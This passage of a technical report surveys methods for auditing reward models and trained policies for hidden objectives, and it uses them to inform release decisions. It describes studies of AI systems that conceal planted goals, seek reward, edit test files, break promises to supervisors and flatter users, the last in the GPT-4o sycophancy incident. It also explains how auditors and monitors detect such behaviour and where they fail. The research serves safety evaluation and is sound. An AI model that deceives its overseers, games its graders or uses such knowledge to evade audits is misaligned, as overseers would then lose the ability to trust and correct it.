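Chen and colleagues suggest using Obj-Disco to choose between datasets. If a developer uses the same reward model for every dataset, the comparison shows which objectives each dataset's prompts bring out, but little about what its annotators preferred. This applies to HH-RLHF, TL;DR, the Skywork collection and Stanford Human Preferences (the source of the Reddit data above). To compare the labels, the developer would have to train a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the same base model, and then run Obj-Disco on a common set of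 prompts.

### What the base model brings

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues ran the test for the fourth source. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings, then ran a token search on each, again asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. They compared words about *agency*, such as "freedom" and "success", with words about *communion*, such as "love" and "family".

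The Llama reward model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma model did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. When both were trained on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Both models had the same labels, so the labels can't explain the remaining difference.

The base models already differed in the same way. Christian and colleagues used the log-ratio formula for recovering a reward, but on two models from different developers, to calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to produce. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second from the bottom, above only a formatting symbol. They repeated this for all 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom"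 scored above "Love" every time. The gap tended to grow with model size.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the data increased. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which didn't close the gap between either model and Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

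These results concern one-word answers, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" may have little effect on how a policy answers an ordinary question. But they show that a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a clean reward model. An auditor who finds an unexpected preference should look for it in the base model before blaming the annotators. Training a second reward model on the same data from a different base takes more compute, but it can show whether the preference came from the base model or the data.

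### A preference that travels through scores

A language model that acts as a judge may have preferences that don't appear in any preference data or written criterion. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether such a preference can reach a policy through the judge's scores alone. Earlier research had found *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's trait from seemingly unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, but in this study the policy never saw any text from the judge.

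The policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, under rules that excluded the names of the animals under study. For the judge, Kim and Choi took a copy of the same model and made it prefer one animal, either by telling it "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning it. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it gave to the text. Kim and Choi then trained the policy on these scores for 80 steps of GRPO, with eight lists per prompt and a KL penalty.

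Training on lists changes a model in many ways that have nothing to do with elephants. Kim and Choi therefore repeated each run with the same starting weights and prompts, but with a judge that preferred another animal, such as the tiger. They measured

B = average of [log P("elephant") − log P("tiger")]

over 40 questions about favourite animals. The transferred preference is half the difference between the two runs:

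S = ½ [(change in B with the elephant judge) − (change in B with the tiger judge)].

The experiment covered 48 combinations of two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two failed because the policy broke the list rules too often. Of the other 46, 17 showed a transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, and one more narrowly missed that threshold. In all 18, the shift was towards the judge's animal, and six of them used only numbers. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect in the remaining 28.

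The effects were small. In the strongest case S was 0.08, so the odds of one animal's name against the other's differed by about 18% between the two runs. In the weakest of the 18 cases, they differed by about 2%. The policies' answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations and found a shift in two, neither of which would remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

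The evidence that the scores caused the transfer is stronger. In two combinations, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and trained on

reward = c + αs,

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. With α at 1, each run receives its own judge's score. With α at 0, both runs receive the same reward. That removed the transfer, although the policies changed about as much overall as before. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the lists was enough to carry the preference.

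The judges left traces in the lists, but a reader wouldn't connect them with animals. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. They also slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. Telling the judge "You hate" the animal instead of "You love" it left much of this number preference in place, so it may often be a side effect of mentioning an animal at all.

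Transfer depended heavily on the judge's base model. None of the 46 combinations with judges from the other model family showed a transfer, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters. Those judges also scored the lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists, which didn't push the policy in the same direction.

Kim and Choi then used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of the 12 combinations showed a transfer at the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. When the policy's implied choices between descriptions of its own manner moved towards the judge's preference, they moved by at most one percentage point. The risk was therefore real but small in this experiment, which used small models and short training. The reward was also a log-probability, whereas most LLM judges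 give a grade against a written criterion. It is not yet known whether coarse grades would transfer the same preferences.

An auditor who read every list would find only invented words and numbers, so reading the text is not enough to uncover the judges' preferences. Obj-Disco might propose "use larger numbers", which could be correct and even predict the reward, but wouldn't show that the judge liked elephants or rudeness. The animal preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on training, so a method that looks for the largest objectives would probably miss it.

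Kim and Choi suggest testing the judge before training. The auditor samples answers from the starting policy and has the judge score them twice, once instructed to favour a disposition such as harshness and once instructed to favour its opposite. The difference between the scores shows which answers a judge with that disposition would favour. The auditor then measures whether making those answers more likely would also shift the policy towards the disposition, which requires access to the policy's weights. In the tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, these measurements identified the three combinations in which the disposition never transferred and predicted the initial direction of the other nine. They predicted the end of training less reliably, by which time two policies had reversed direction, and they cover only dispositions that the auditor thinks to name.

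A developer can also use a judge from a different model family, but this may make the policy worse. *RewardBench 2* found that policies can do worse when the reward model comes from another family, so it makes sense to compare both kinds of judge in a short trial run first.

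## Checking whether the trained model has taken up the objective

Even a complete description of a reward signal isn't enough to tell us what a policy learned from it. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with bulleted lists, for example, policies trained on it could still differ in ways that only show up in new situations.

| What the policy learned | Requests like those in training | Other requests | After learning that the grader now dislikes lists |
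|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about lists, because it never tried them | No lists | No lists | No lists |
| A narrow habit | Lists | Few lists | Lists, on requests like those in training |
| A general preference for lists | Lists | Lists | Lists |
| To write whatever the grader rewards | Lists | Lists, if it expects a grader to like them | No lists |

Counting lists in a model's responses to familiar requests can identify only a policy that never tried lists in training. A developer who saved the rollouts can confirm that the policy never tried lists by searching the rollouts for them. To tell a habit from a general preference, an auditor needs requests unlike those in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead.

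They call the behaviour in the last row *reward-seeking*, where a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test or a monitor after release. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward to get a high score. A model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may do so out of habit, without representing the grader.

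### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which researchers planted reward-seeking in a model and asked four teams to find it. The researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. They then prepared the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as follows:

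1. They trained it on documents, written by a language model, that described the 52 biases as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held out the other 5.
3. They tested whether it also exploited the 5 held-out biases, as well as new ones that they introduced during the test.
4. In parallel, they trained it never to admit its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

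The model exploited biases that were only described in its training text. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to do this, because the only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the claim that reward models favour them. The researchers concluded that the model was aiming for a high reward model score. Testing a real reward model would not have revealed this goal, since the biases were fictional.

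The teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model, and they had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed could not see any training data.

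All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model to list all the reward model biases it could. Along the way, they catalogued odd answers and asked the model to rate its own personality (its score for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10). They also wrote the opening of a private note for the model to continue, and the continuations sometimes described taking care not to mention reward models.

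The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, checked which sparse autoencoder features activated, and found one that responded to text about reward model biases. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

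The sparse autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular answer. A search based on an omelette recipe with chocolate returns only other recipes. But the features active while the model writes such a recipe include some that represent reward model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate.

The scores alone are weak evidence that access to the data matters. If access made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the one without it. Every successful team relied on the documents, which is stronger evidence. However, a real objective may not come from such documents. A preference for lists could come from thousands of ordinary comparisons, none of which mentions lists or reward models. Anthropic makes a similar point and advises against drawing strong conclusions from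 the teams' relative performance.

### Automated auditors

Unlike a human team, a language model agent can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, scepticism towards AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, or by a stronger method that also penalises confessions directly. These combinations gave 56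 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
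| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
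| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The difference came from the helper model, which wrote and ran many varied prompts at once. On its own, the agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Some tools distracted the agent. Models shifted towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent pursued these leads. Petri's summaries helped the agent notice deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 when it could only chat.

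Tools that read the model's activations did worse overall than the helper-model tools, but they sometimes helped a lot. On one model trained on documents, the agent found the skepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two helper-model tools.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. The best tool, raw text continuation with a helper, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. With this tool, the model continues plain text, so it suits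 models that learned their behaviour from plain text.

None of the tools gave the agent access to the training data, which had been decisive in the auditing game. The success rate also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that named the planted behaviour and nine nonexistent ones would count as fully successful, so these results are weak evidence of how often the agent raises false alarms.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on two benign models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, which made them easier to catch. With so few models, the results are consistent at 95% confidence with a true detection rate as low as 37% or a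 false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### The grader gap

An auditor who suspects a model of reward-seeking could tell it what its grader prefers and see whether it complies. But a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, saw one model side with users because it reasoned that the graders would reward this.

They therefore wrote fictional news articles, memos and other documents about what a grader prefers, and fine-tuned the model on them. The documents never describe an AI following these preferences, so the model can't simply imitate one.

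A single belief isn't enough for the test. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues separate these explanations by putting the grader in conflict with another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They train two copies of the model on opposite facts:

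- Copy A learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
- Copy B learns that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the *grader gap* is

gap = R(copy A) − R(copy B).

Suppose copy A uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and copy B in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −30 points, in the users' favour.

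Percentage points can hide a large effect when a model nearly always writes comprehensions anyway. Højmark and colleagues therefore usually report the gap in log-odds:

gap = log [R(A) / (1 − R(A))] − log [R(B) / (1 − R(B))].

For rates of 70% and 40%, the log-odds gap is 1.25, so copy A's odds of using a comprehension are 3.5 times copy B's. Rates of 98% and 94% differ by only 4 points, but their log-odds gap is 1.14, almost as large as in the first case.

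The gap compares the grader with users, so it can be zero for more than one reason. A model would show no gap if it ignored both, or if it gave both equally heavy weight. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model might show no gap because the fine-tuning worked badly.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers blame that version's training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training did move it towards users. This is plausible, but it means the measure detected the direction of the change more reliably than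 the final preference.

### Reward-seeking during an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

They used three choices of coding style (comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors) and four authorities. One authority, a fictional EU law, was a control expected to have little influence on the model. With three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two copies for each comparison, they needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. They measured the gap on 14 sets of coding tasks.

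On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Tasks | Grader and users | Grader and OpenAI's leadership | Grader and EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise not to use a tool | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
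| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These probabilities measure confidence that the gap grew, not how much it grew. Each point in the average is based on about 25,000 answers, so even a small change can produce a high probability. In the comparison between users and EU law, one of the three without the grader, the probability was 0.980 although the gap changed comparatively little. The probabilities also account only for randomness in sampling answers. They leave out variation between fine-tunings and between reinforcement learning runs, because each condition had one fine-tuned copy and all the checkpoints came from a single run.

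An honesty test shows the size of the effect more clearly. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
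|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 answers, so the 95% margins are roughly ±7 points for the early gap and ±5 for the late one. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint could therefore look honest or dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

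### Other explanations for the growing gap

The late checkpoint might simply have been better at using what it had read. Both checkpoints could recall the grader's preferences when asked directly, but the late one mentioned the documents more often while reasoning about a task. On ten of the task sets, the share of the longest stretches of reasoning that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% at the earlier checkpoint to 11% at the late one.

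Højmark and colleagues tried to rule out better recall as the explanation by counting only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each authority opposing the grader. But on those ten sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and sometimes none. Answers that mention the grader may also be unusual in other ways. Better recall could therefore still plausibly explain part of the growth.

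The model might also have come to believe the documents about the grader more than the others. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every authority and didn't clearly favour the grader. They treat this as weak evidence because a stated rating may not reflect how much a document affects behaviour.

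Another possibility is that a coding model associates style rules with graders more than with users or company leaders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by putting the grader in conflict with Python's official style guide, but they have not yet run that experiment.

In an online discussion of the work, one reader noted that the supposed policies of OpenAI's leadership were odd, since few companies have strict views on quotation marks. The reader also noted that the checkpoints had no safety training. Such training might teach a model to give the developer's wishes more weight. But the reader added that gpt-oss-120b, which had safety training, leaned towards the grader before anyone modified it.

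The same reader suggested several ways the preference could have arisen. Language models learn about tests and evaluators from ordinary text, and reinforcement learning may strengthen these concepts whenever they help predict what will earn a reward. Unusually clear grading cues in the training tasks, or prompts that resemble school assignments, could add to this effect. These ideas are mostly compatible with reward-seeking and could explain its origin. If they are right, it might be weaker in conversations that don't look like tests, though nobody has yet used this method to check. The reader proposed looking for the relevant internal features and switching them off.

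Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind from another company, Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 represented hackable and less hackable training environments differently. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

Another reader asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust such documents. One of the researchers replied that training on false documents might stop working on more capable models, and that developers could probably train even current models to notice false facts. A developer who wants to keep using the test therefore has a reason to keep it out of training.

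### Removing an objective or its signs

More training may remove an objective that a model has taken up or only stop the model from showing it. In ongoing work from 2026, researchers planted three simple objectives in small models and compared five training methods for removing them. Each of these models chose the multiple-choice answer that a hint pointed to. The hint was a piece of grading code, a block of metadata or the opinion of a fictitious authority.

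Before the clean-up, the planted models followed the hint 98.5% to 100% of the time. The table shows how much each method reduced this rate, in percentage points, averaged over the three objectives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 69 | 92 | 89 |
| SDFT, a form of self-distillation | 3 | 35 | not tested |
| PPO | 0 | 42 | 1 |
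| GRPO | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate by an average of 83 points, with a range of 63 to 95 across the conditions. GRPO and PPO together averaged a 13-point reduction, but their results varied widely. With the grading-code hint, GRPO reduced the Llama model's rate by 82 and 77 points in two runs, but did not reduce it in a third run that differed only in its random seed.

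GRPO failed because the planted models were so consistent that every answer in a group earned the same reward, which left no training signal. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 30 questions at ordinary settings, and none ignored the hint. A developer who tried to correct permissiveness with GRPO after the policy had stopped refusing altogether would have the same problem.

DPO can fail less visibly, and a developer who watched only the training loss would have thought the repair had worked. The loss fell as expected, but in eight of the nine conditions, the models kept following the hint almost as often as before.

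To test whether the clean-up had removed an objective or only suppressed it, the researchers trained the cleaned models further on ordinary material. The objectives mostly did not return, although the researchers had expected them to. After a clean-up with supervised fine-tuning, the smaller models followed hints on new questions about 47% of the time, though the rate varied widely between conditions. Further supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 33%, and further DPO raised it only to 51%.

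The clearest rebound came in the only condition where DPO had worked. DPO reduced gpt-oss-20b's use of metadata hints from 99% to 31%, but a second round of DPO on ordinary material raised it to 90.5%. Even this doesn't establish that the planted objective survived, because the model had followed those hints 88.5% of the time before the objective was planted and may have returned to its original behavior.

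The researchers say supervised fine-tuning erased the objectives, because the cleaned models followed hints no more often than models that had never been given a hidden objective. This is good evidence that the behaviour had disappeared on questions of that kind. But the clean-up data contained the same kinds of questions and hints as the planting data, relabelled with correct answers, so a model could learn to ignore these hints and still exploit others. The researchers acknowledge that the threat is artificial, that the objectives are simple and that a real developer would not know exactly what had gone wrong.

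Reward-seeking would be harder to remove. If a developer penalises flattery, a reward-seeking model can learn that flattery now lowers its score and continue to produce whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. Its answers on the training tasks could be identical to those of a model that no longer seeks reward. Measuring the grader gap before and after the repair would be more informative than counting flattering answers.

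### What planted objectives can establish

Planted objectives can show that a method fails, and they allow a fair comparison of methods tried on the same models. Including models with nothing planted can also measure false alarms, although these models may have undesirable habits of their own. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such habits from their base model, so some of their agent's guesses that were counted as wrong may have described real behaviour.

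A detection rate measured on planted objectives does not carry over to objectives that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent's success depended heavily on the training method, even though the 14 behaviours stayed the same. Nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, closely resembles the way a model picks up an unintended objective.

The bias could go in either direction. Planted objectives may be easier to find because narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that researchers can often interpret. One sentence can also usually describe a planted objective, whereas an objective learned from a large mixture of preference data may be a vague tendency with many exceptions. But planted objectives may also be harder to find, because the models in AuditBench and the auditing game were trained to conceal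 what they were doing. A policy that writes long answers because of a biased reward model hasn't been trained to hide it, and an auditor can detect the habit by counting words.

A more realistic approach is to plant the flaw in the reward and then train the model with reinforcement learning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with two models by rewarding any code that passed its tests. Both learned to edit the test files without being shown how. When Højmark and colleagues tested these models with comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

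Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss model took up reward hacking more strongly, which fits its larger increase. These two cases are better evidence about unplanned objectives than a model trained to imitate a flaw, because the behaviour arose in much the same way as unplanned objectives do. However, Redwood already knew what behaviour to look for, because it had chosen a reward that was easy to cheat.

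## Using an audit in a release decision

An audit can change what a developer does before reinforcement learning, during it, or before release. Repairs take more work at each later stage because more training already depends on the reward.

| When the finding arrives | What is still cheap to repair | What is no longer cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Labels, reward model, weights of combined rewards, choice of prompts | Nothing, apart from retraining the reward model |
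| During reinforcement learning | Reward weights for the remaining steps | Training steps since the last good checkpoint |
| Before release | The policy's behaviour, through instructions or a short round of fine-tuning | The reward, because a new one requires a new run |

Before the run, a developer can correct labels and retrain the reward model, as Movva and colleagues did with the LMArena votes, without discarding any policy training. Counterfactual pairs work at this stage. Obj-Disco needs checkpoints, which don't exist yet, but a short pilot run on a small model can supply them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company took a similar precaution in August 2026, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it assessed model behaviour in smaller ones. A pilot can still miss behaviours that the small policy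 never tries.

The number of training steps lost to fixing a reward during a run depends on how early someone notices the problem. Suppose a 500-step run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the policy starts becoming more permissive at about step 220. A developer who notices at step 350 can return to step 200 and change the reward, losing 150 steps. Making the same repair at the end of the run loses 300 steps. Delay also makes a correction with GRPO harder, because the policy may have stopped refusing altogether.

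Just before release, a developer can fine-tune the policy or change its *system prompt*, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Neither changes the reward, so the next model trained on the same reward may learn the same behaviour. It therefore makes sense to do most of the testing before the main training run and use the last check to find problems that earlier tests missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

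OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to a combination of changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

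The company had plenty of evidence before the launch, but little of it was about sycophancy:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
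| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

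A test of the reward before training could have caught much of this. An auditor would write candid and flattering versions of the same answers and score them with the complete reward, old and new signals together. Testing only the individual signals might not be enough. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.30 points above a flattering one, and a new signal scores the flattering one 0.50 points higher. (These figures are invented.) If the new signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer leads by

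0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14.

If the developer adds two such signals at 20% each, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. Each signal would have passed if tested alone. Under GRPO, even a gap this small can steer training when the answers otherwise score alike.

Obj-Disco might also have found the problem from checkpoints if its proposer had detected flattery. The most direct check before release would have been a sycophancy test comparing the update with the previous version. The testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" could have prompted one. That impression is hard to weigh against a positive A/B test, but a measured rise in how often the model endorses a bad plan is much easier to act on.

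A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well. Checking the feedback for recording errors would have missed the problem too, since users may sincerely like agreeable answers. Tests of single answers could also miss it, because a user might enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

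OpenAI then changed its launch review. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early test phase for some launches. These changes all concern tests of the finished model. The first account also mentions changing the reward to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback.

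*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could keep most of that benefit by using thumbs-down votes to find answers to investigate, without rewarding the policy for thumbs-up votes.

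### Goblins and a reward for nerdiness

In another case, OpenAI did audit the reward, but got the result too late to use it for one model. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

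The first clue came from usage data. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage nerdiness scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

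This is good evidence, but it isn't a counterfactual test. Outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the output would show how much the word itself added to the score.

The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks such a habit can spread when model outputs, including rewarded ones that mention goblins, are reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

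OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. A developer who finds a hidden objective should therefore check the reward, whether the behaviour has spread beyond the prompts on which it was rewarded, and whether the policy's outputs have entered other training data.

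### A decision table

To turn findings into decisions, a developer needs to settle four questions in advance.

**How severe is the behaviour?** A finding is serious if the behaviour, such as helping with crimes, could contribute to substantial harm or hide other failures. It is minor if the behaviour, such as mentioning goblins too often, mainly annoys people.

**How strongly does the objective affect the reward?** This can be measured as the average change in score across counterfactual pairs, divided by the typical standard deviation of rewards for answers to the same prompt. A change of half a standard deviation or more could count as strong. This is better than using the regression weight, which is a poor measure, as the permissiveness case showed.

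**Has the policy learned the behaviour?** It has if it shows the behaviour more often than the starting model does on new prompts. Finding no cases is reassuring only if the test was large. If none of 300 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them made a relevant request each week, a 1% rate would mean 5,000 harmful answers a week.

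**Do different methods agree?** A counterfactual test counts as a second method alongside Obj-Disco because the two have different weaknesses. Repeating Obj-Disco with the same proposer doesn't add another method, since every run shares the proposer's blind spots.

The table below is a proposal, not an industry standard, and its thresholds are matters of judgement.

| Severity | Strength in the reward | Presence in the policy | Agreement | Action |
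|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Strong or weak | Increased | Two or more methods | Hold the release, repair the reward, retrain and audit again |
| Serious | Unknown or not found | Increased | Policy tests only | Hold the release, repair the policy and look for the cause in the reward, starting model and other training data |
| Serious | Strong | Not seen | Two or more methods | Stop training on this reward until it is repaired; test a finished policy much more widely before release |
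| Serious | Weak | Not seen | Two or more methods | Test every further checkpoint and repair the reward before the next run |
| Serious | Strong or weak | Not seen | One method | Run a different kind of test before deciding |
| Minor | Strong | Increased | Two or more methods | Release if users can tolerate it, and repair the reward before the next run |
| Minor | Any other combination | | | Record the finding and watch for it after release |

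If the policy already shows a serious behaviour, a weak effect in the reward is not a reason to release the policy. The strength of the effect matters more when the behaviour hasn't appeared yet, because a strong incentive is more likely to produce it in a longer training run.

The permissiveness that Chen and colleagues found belongs in the first row. Its weight was only 0.08, but it involved illegal and unethical acts, and samples from the final checkpoint confirmed the behaviour. Bai and colleagues' results for models trained mainly on helpfulness are independent evidence about the reward.

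Chen and colleagues don't report how much training increased the permissiveness, so the developer should measure this while the release is on hold by giving the starting model and the trained policy the same harmful requests. With 500 requests per model, a rise in compliance from 20% to 30% would be clearly detectable, because the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points.

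The repair should depend on the cause. The labels covered only helpfulness, so correcting individual ones would do little. The developer could add harmlessness comparisons to the preference data and retrain the reward model, or combine it with the matching harmlessness model that Ray2333 publishes. Chen and colleagues' patch, which replaced the whole reward, is riskier. After any of these repairs, the developer should also test the new policy on harmless requests, in case it refuses them.

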